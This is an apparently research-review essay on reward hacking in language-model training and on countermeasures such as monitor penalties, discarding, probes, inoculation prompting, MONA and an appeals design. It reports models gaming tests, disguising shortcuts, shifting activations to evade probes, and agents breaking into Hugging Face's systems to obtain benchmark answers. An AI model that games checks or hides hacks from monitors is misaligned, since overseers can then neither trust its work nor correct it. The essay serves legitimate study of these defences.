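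Josh Levy made a related point about the experiments by Baker and colleagues, who showed their monitor the agent's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits, to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. Levy argues that this also made obfuscation the easiest thing to learn, because the agent had to disguise only its reasoning and not the hack itself. If the monitor had read everything, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the hack in both the reasoning and the actions. If so, the experiments make training on a monitor that sees the full record look more dangerous than it is.

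Some readers of the essay were unpersuaded. One argued that developers need a held-out measurement to tell whether training produced good behaviour or obfuscation, so they should give it up only in an emergency. The essay's author agreed that held-out tests are valuable but questioned whether they are as essential as in ordinary machine learning, comparing the situation to parenting, where parents rarely avoid teaching a child how to behave in a situation just to save it as a test. The analogy is limited because parents still see their children in situations they never taught them about, while a developer who trained on every available verifier would have no such opportunity before deployment.

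### What OpenAI says it does

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the system that monitors the company's own agents. The system has four automated layers: probes that read activations, a model that reviews what the agent did, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation. People then respond to the findings. The account separately discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate or evade, so the company now counts evasion among the problems a monitoring system has to solve.

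The layers don't all use the same record, which should make them less likely to make the same mistakes. That needs to be measured, and OpenAI lists several ways to evaluate the system: recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat it. Recorded incidents are the weakest evidence about shared blind spots, because someone has to notice an incident before it can be recorded. An audit of ordinary traffic can find misconduct that every layer missed.

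OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) divides the company's checks into fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors search for misbehaviour. Fixed evaluations are the most vulnerable to developers gradually redesigning a model around them, because developers can run the same ones on every new version. Developers have less to adapt to when auditors change their approach each time.

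Companies also keep the chain of thought from some verifiers. According to the 2026 essay, OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they do this with the judges they use to train models to follow written principles. Following such a rule takes careful engineering. Anthropic repeatedly trained on chains of thought by accident, according to the essay, and the penalty that reached Gemini's reasoning was also a mistake.

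## Rewards and responses that make evasion pay less

When a verifier catches a shortcut, developers can fix the task so the shortcut stops working, discard the attempt, penalise it, or use it to write a better example for the model to imitate. Each response has a different effect on the shortcuts the verifier missed.

In the vowel task, for example, two of the eight attempts counted vowels, one was an open lookup, one was a disguised lookup and four failed. If a monitor flags only the open lookup, GRPO assigns each kind of passing program the advantage shown in the table.

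| Response to the flagged lookup | Counting programs | Open lookup | Disguised lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Discard the attempt | +1.15 | none | +1.15 |
| Cancel its reward | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Repair the task by adding a hidden test | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Discarding the open lookup stops training from reinforcing it but doesn't push the model away from it. Cancelling the reward does, but with either response, training still reinforces the disguised lookup as much as the honest programs. Only repairing the loophole weakens the disguised lookup, because it changes the verdict on work that the monitor never flagged. However, developers have to understand a loophole to repair it, and they often can't understand every loophole before training continues.

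### Penalising or discarding

A benchmark from December 2025 compared penalties with discarding. It trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. The prompt named the function that would test the solution. If the model defined its own function with that name, that function replaced the real test, and the program could pass without solving the problem. Passing earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned another 0.5. The untrained model tried the trick in 0.09% of attempts. In every run without a countermeasure, the trick became dominant within about 100 training steps, and the trained models hacked 79% of the time on separate problems.

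When the monitor was always right, hacking stayed near zero with a 3-point penalty and reached only 0.9% with discarding. Both sets of models programmed better than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the designers.

They then flipped 10% or 30% of the verdicts at random, and tried two real monitors, a probe and a judge model. Less accurate monitors produced models that were worse at programming, because more honest work was penalised or discarded. Hacking rose above 20% in four of the runs with discarding but in only one with a penalty. At the same monitor accuracy, discarding reduced programming ability by about 2.3 percentage points less than the penalty did.

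Penalizing detected hacks worked better than discarding them because penalties can push the average reward for hacking below that for honest work. When detected hacks are only discarded, the ones the monitor misses still earn full reward. Discarding also leaves fewer attempts to learn from. In one run, the probe discarded more than half of the attempts, and the hacks it missed dominated the update.

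A short calculation shows how large a penalty has to be. Let s be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, c the share of hacks that the monitor catches, and f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. If the penalty is w times the reward for passing, then, in units of that reward and ignoring formatting,

average for hacking = 1 − w × c

average for honest work = s − w × f.

Honest work earns more reward than evasion when w × (c − f) > 1 − s, where w is the penalty as a multiple of the reward, c is the chance that the monitor flags evasion, f is the chance that it flags honest work, and s is the share of problems the model solves honestly. If 10% of the monitor's verdicts are flipped, c = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so a penalty equal to the reward is large enough only if the model solves more than 20% of the problems. The untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems, so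 it started close to this threshold. With 30% of verdicts flipped, the model would have to solve more than 60%.

On a problem the model never solves, the penalty has to exceed 1.25 times the reward even with the better monitor. This helps explain a run in which hacking took over even though the monitor stayed about 90% accurate. Hacks earned an average of 0.8 points, including the formatting reward, while most failed attempts earned 0.5. The designers calculated that a 4-point penalty would have lowered the average for hacks to −0.10, but it would also have punished honest work more severely when the monitor wrongly flagged it.

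### When the monitor's errors can be learned

The benchmark had only three runs per condition. A larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), used ten, trained for twice as long, and had less encouraging results. With an ordinary penalty from a probe or a judge model, most runs still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors with equal or higher accuracy before training. The simulated errors were random, so the model couldn't learn to cause them.

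The original benchmark found no hacking in three runs with a probe penalty. Its probe was trained on examples of the same loophole, while the standard probe in the follow-up was trained on other data, which probably explains much of the difference. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on hacks from three of their own runs. When they repeated those runs with a penalty from this probe, none ended in hacking. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, but the model's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. The low hacking rate alone would not have shown a developer that the probe was becoming less reliable.

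Larger penalties have a drawback that the calculation above leaves out. A bigger w increases the loss from getting caught, but also the gain from fooling the monitor. In the follow-up, weak penalties failed to stop hacking. With the strongest, which grew with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers that the probe scored favourably.

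With probes, discarding kept the model's activations from shifting to evade the probe, although some runs still learned hacks that the probe could not recognise from the start. Discarding brought no benefit with judge models. The best response therefore depends on the monitor. Penalties suppress more hacking when the monitor's errors are random, while discarding better preserves a probe that the model could learn to fool.

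Giving the model easier problems reduced hacking without any monitor. When the untrained model could solve 49% of the problems instead of 20%, hacking took over in 60% of runs instead of all of them, and it did so about 70 steps later on average. Easier problems raise s, the chance that honest work succeeds.

Wong and colleagues combined these lessons in two other tasks. In one, a model answering medical questions could earn half marks by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Easier questions, a stronger judge and a lower threshold for flagging answers cut this behaviour by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, without reducing the quality of the answers. In the other, models writing biographies could gain marks by inventing facts. The improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9.

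A researcher who had worked on FAR's experiments with deception probes disputed the explanation for the shifting activations. The researcher argued that training on successful hacks changes what the model regards as deceptive, so a deception probe has less to detect, even though the model hasn't learned to fool the probe in particular. The researcher gave the models a 20-question quiz on whether overriding a test was acceptable. The original model endorsed it on 6 questions, a model trained without a probe on 10, and one trained with a probe penalty on 14. A model trained only to imitate the hacks of the probe-penalty model endorsed it on 12, and its activations shifted about as much, although its own training involved no probe.

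The imitation result is good evidence that learning from the hacks can cause the shift without direct pressure from a probe. But the penalty had helped select those hacks, which were sneakier than the ones models wrote without it, so both explanations could be partly right. They suggest different remedies, since a better probe would help little if the model no longer represents the behaviour as deceptive.

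### Permitting the shortcut

Learning to hack may affect a model's behavior beyond the task if it changes what the model treats as acceptable. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack during training could become misaligned more generally. They also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers permit or even request the hack in the training prompt, then remove that permission before using the model. A model that uses a permitted hack is following instructions, so rewarding it doesn't reinforce disobedience. The method substantially reduced the spread of misalignment in their experiments.

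Inoculation limits what a model learns from hacking, but it doesn't make hacking less rewarding. In the formula p ∝ p₀ × exp(r/β), permitting the shortcut leaves its reward r unchanged and probably raises its starting frequency p₀, so developers should expect at least as much hacking during training as before. *Vili Kohonen's shortform* argues that inoculation is a way to limit bad generalisation and that developers shouldn't use it against reward hacking itself.

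The December 2025 benchmark tested whether models kept hacking after permission to do so was removed. It compared several prompts, including one stating that the model's only objective was to pass the tests. Afterwards, some models rarely hacked and others nearly always did. The prompt that best prevented later hacking also explained the loophole, but it reduced programming ability the most.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the experiments measured different things. When a reader pointed to a chart in Anthropic's paper that seemed to cover hacking after training, the benchmark's designers replied that the chart showed models explicitly told not to hack, while their own test gave no such instruction. A model could avoid wider misalignment and still hack when it hasn't been told not to.

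Choosing a good inoculation prompt is difficult too. In a separate discussion of the method, Anthropic reports that how well a prompt brings out a behaviour is only a noisy guide to how well it inoculates against that behaviour. In some cases, the benefit also shrank with more passes through the training data. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that when a prompt requests a shortcut, a model that solves the problem honestly has disobeyed the prompt, and training rewards it for disobeying.

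In a variant called recontextualization, the model makes its attempts under the ordinary prompt, and developers add the permission to hack only when they compute the update, so the permission doesn't encourage extra hacks during the attempts. Anthropic cites work by Azarbal and colleagues in which a method of this kind reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes another way to change what a model learns without changing the reward. A language model assigns probabilities to the words of a prompt as well as to its own answer. During training, the method penalises changes to the probabilities of the prompt's words but not to those of the answer. On three tasks, it kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, and accuracy was as good or better. The researchers suspect that models learn to hack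 partly by changing how they represent the task. If the result holds for larger models, it weakens one premise of the argument that models will learn to evade the verifier, because an update could then favour honest work over a shortcut even when both earn the same score.

### Approving each step in advance

Some hacks need several steps, and an early step may earn little until a later one takes advantage of it. If a model writes both a program and the tests for it, for example, it can write tests that are correct but trivial and then pass them easily. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for such plans by changing which rewards affect which steps. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and training proceeds as follows:

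1. The model takes a step, such as writing the tests.
2. An overseer, which may be a person or a model, rates the step before anyone sees where it leads. The rating includes how useful the overseer expects the step to be later.
3. The update to that step uses only this rating and any immediate reward.
4. The model takes the next step and receives a separate rating, which has no effect on the reward for the first.

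Suppose trivial and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being correct, and the model's program passes trivial tests 95% of the time and thorough ones 50% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the expected reward for passing, which gives trivial tests 1.95 points and thorough tests 1.50, so training favours trivial tests. MONA leaves out the reward for passing, so both start with 1 point. If the overseer adds 0.6 for thorough tests and 0.2 for trivial ones, training favours thorough tests. If the overseer can't tell them apart, both get the same score and training still doesn't favour trivial tests.

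Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that under MONA, the model has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step. They also tested the programming example with Gemini 1.5 Flash, running each method ten times. The feedback on the tests was based on whether they were correct and valid, but not on how much they covered. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and high rewards, but the programs did badly on thorough held-out tests. The MONA models received less reward but wrote better programs.

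The lower reward in this experiment was not a real loss, because ordinary training got its extra reward through false acceptances. But MONA can hurt performance when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating the move in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems because they thought the risks from incomprehensible plans were still limited.

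The overseer might make better predictions by looking at how earlier steps turned out, but Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step hacking can return when approval depends on observed outcomes. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as a lookup that the overseer approves.

### Turning the verdict into a lesson

Rewards and approvals can only select among the steps a model takes. If all eight attempts at the vowel task are lookups that pass, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Given a written critique explaining that the program must also work for other words, the model could write a counting program that wasn't among its attempts.

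Anthropic's 2022 constitutional AI method used critiques this way. A model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, criticised its answers according to a written principle, and revised them. After several rounds, developers trained the model to produce the final revision directly. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a version that targets reward hacking. After an attempt, the model sees the verifier's output and explains how it could have served the user better and which tricks may have fooled the verifier. A copy of the model reads this explanation and writes a better answer. Developers then train the original model to give that answer without seeing the explanation.

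The wording of the critique affects what the model learns. "The program fails on other words" describes the true standard, so the natural response is to count the vowels, but "The reasoning mentions a lookup" describes what the monitor detected, so the model could respond by deleting the mention. The essay therefore suggests using a detected case to draw general principles that also cover disguised versions of the same misconduct. It presents this approach as less likely than a penalty to teach concealment, but offers no experiment that compares them.

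Developers also have to decide which revisions are good enough to train on. If they keep only those that a verifier passes, they are again selecting for whatever passes it. Suppose a revision of a given kind passes the filter with probability a, and the model learns to reproduce exactly the mix of revisions that pass. After n rounds,

p ∝ p₀ × aⁿ.

This is the earlier formula for a training run, with ln a in place of the reward and n in place of 1/β. The table uses the starting mix from that example and treats its average rewards as pass rates of 0.3 for honest work, 0.2 for open shortcuts and 0.9 for disguised ones.

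| Rounds of filtering | Honest work | Open shortcuts | Disguised shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 90.9% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 2.2% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 26.9% | 0.4% | 72.7% |

A single round favors disguised shortcuts only weakly, but repeated rounds approach the result of reinforcement learning. The table is based on the assumption that the critiques don't improve the work. If they raised the pass rate of honest revisions from 0.3 to 0.9, disguised shortcuts would not become more common relative to honest work in any round.

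Filtering can fail even when it removes the hacks it targets. In an Anthropic experiment that the essay cites, researchers let one model learn to hack, removed the hacks from its output and trained a second model on the rest. The second model still hacked and showed signs of misalignment, perhaps because the remaining examples carried subtler traces of the first model's habits. Khalifa and colleagues had prevented cheating by removing about 190 bad demonstrations, but those came from a model that cheated only occasionally, so the source of the examples may matter as much as the filter.

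OpenAI filters training examples in deliberative alignment, a method that teaches models to reason about written safety rules. A copy of the model reads the rules and writes its reasoning and answers, and OpenAI keeps only those that follow the rules. Bronson Schoen objected in the essay's comments that OpenAI has not published evidence that this keeps the reasoning informative. Schoen had seen versions of o3 from before its safety training, and their reasoning lacked the extreme repetition of odd phrases found in the final model. As Schoen acknowledged, this doesn't prove the method caused the change.

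### Designing training like a court

A proposal from August 2026 combines many of these measures and treats reward hacking as a problem of institutional design. It begins with a case that Wong and colleagues also mention, in which agents from an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. According to the proposal, missing files made the task impossible and the agents had no way to report this, so cheating was the only way to earn a reward.

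The proposed remedy is to let an agent stop and appeal by submitting evidence that a task is impossible or a verifier is broken, together with the probability that the appeal will succeed. A separate verifier would decide the appeal, or pass it to more capable verifiers and finally to people if it is difficult. The agent's reward for the appeal would depend on the Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, so exaggerating the chance of success would reduce the agent's expected reward. If an appeal has a 30% chance of success, an agent that states 30% has an expected score of 0.21, while one that states 90% has an expected score of 0.57.

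After each completed task, the agent would also have to confess any hacks, with a separate reward for the accuracy of the confession. A verifier with a record of past hacks would inspect the work independently. A higher verifier would settle disagreements and audit some cases at random, even when the agent confessed to nothing and the inspection found nothing wrong. The proposal compares these arrangements to a legal system, with evidence, precedents and higher courts.

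The right of appeal has the best support. In the earlier calculation, s = 0 for an impossible task, which makes hacking hardest to deter. A successful appeal would let honest work earn some reward, and the experiments with easier problems suggest that this would reduce hacking. Developers would also learn from successful appeals which tasks to repair.

The higher courts are less convincing, because their judges may share the lower court's blind spots. Wong and colleagues examined models trained against one judge and found that the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The accuracy of three other judges, which the models had never trained against, fell by 30 to 34 points on the same work. More capable judges held up better when used in training, so a stronger higher court may help, but adding more judges of similar ability might not.

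Confessions have a related weakness. The agent would have to predict whether the verifier had missed each hack it confessed. These predictions would show developers where the verifier fails, but making them might also teach the agent where it fails, because the same network produces the confessions and the work. The proposal acknowledges this danger and also notes that the Brier score rewards agreement with the higher verifier, which may itself be wrong.

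A human court faces much weaker pressure than a verifier does in training, because few defendants appear before it thousands of times and no training algorithm strengthens whatever led to each acquittal. Nobody has yet tested the whole system, but developers could test the right of appeal separately by giving agents tasks known to be impossible and comparing how often they hack with and without that right.
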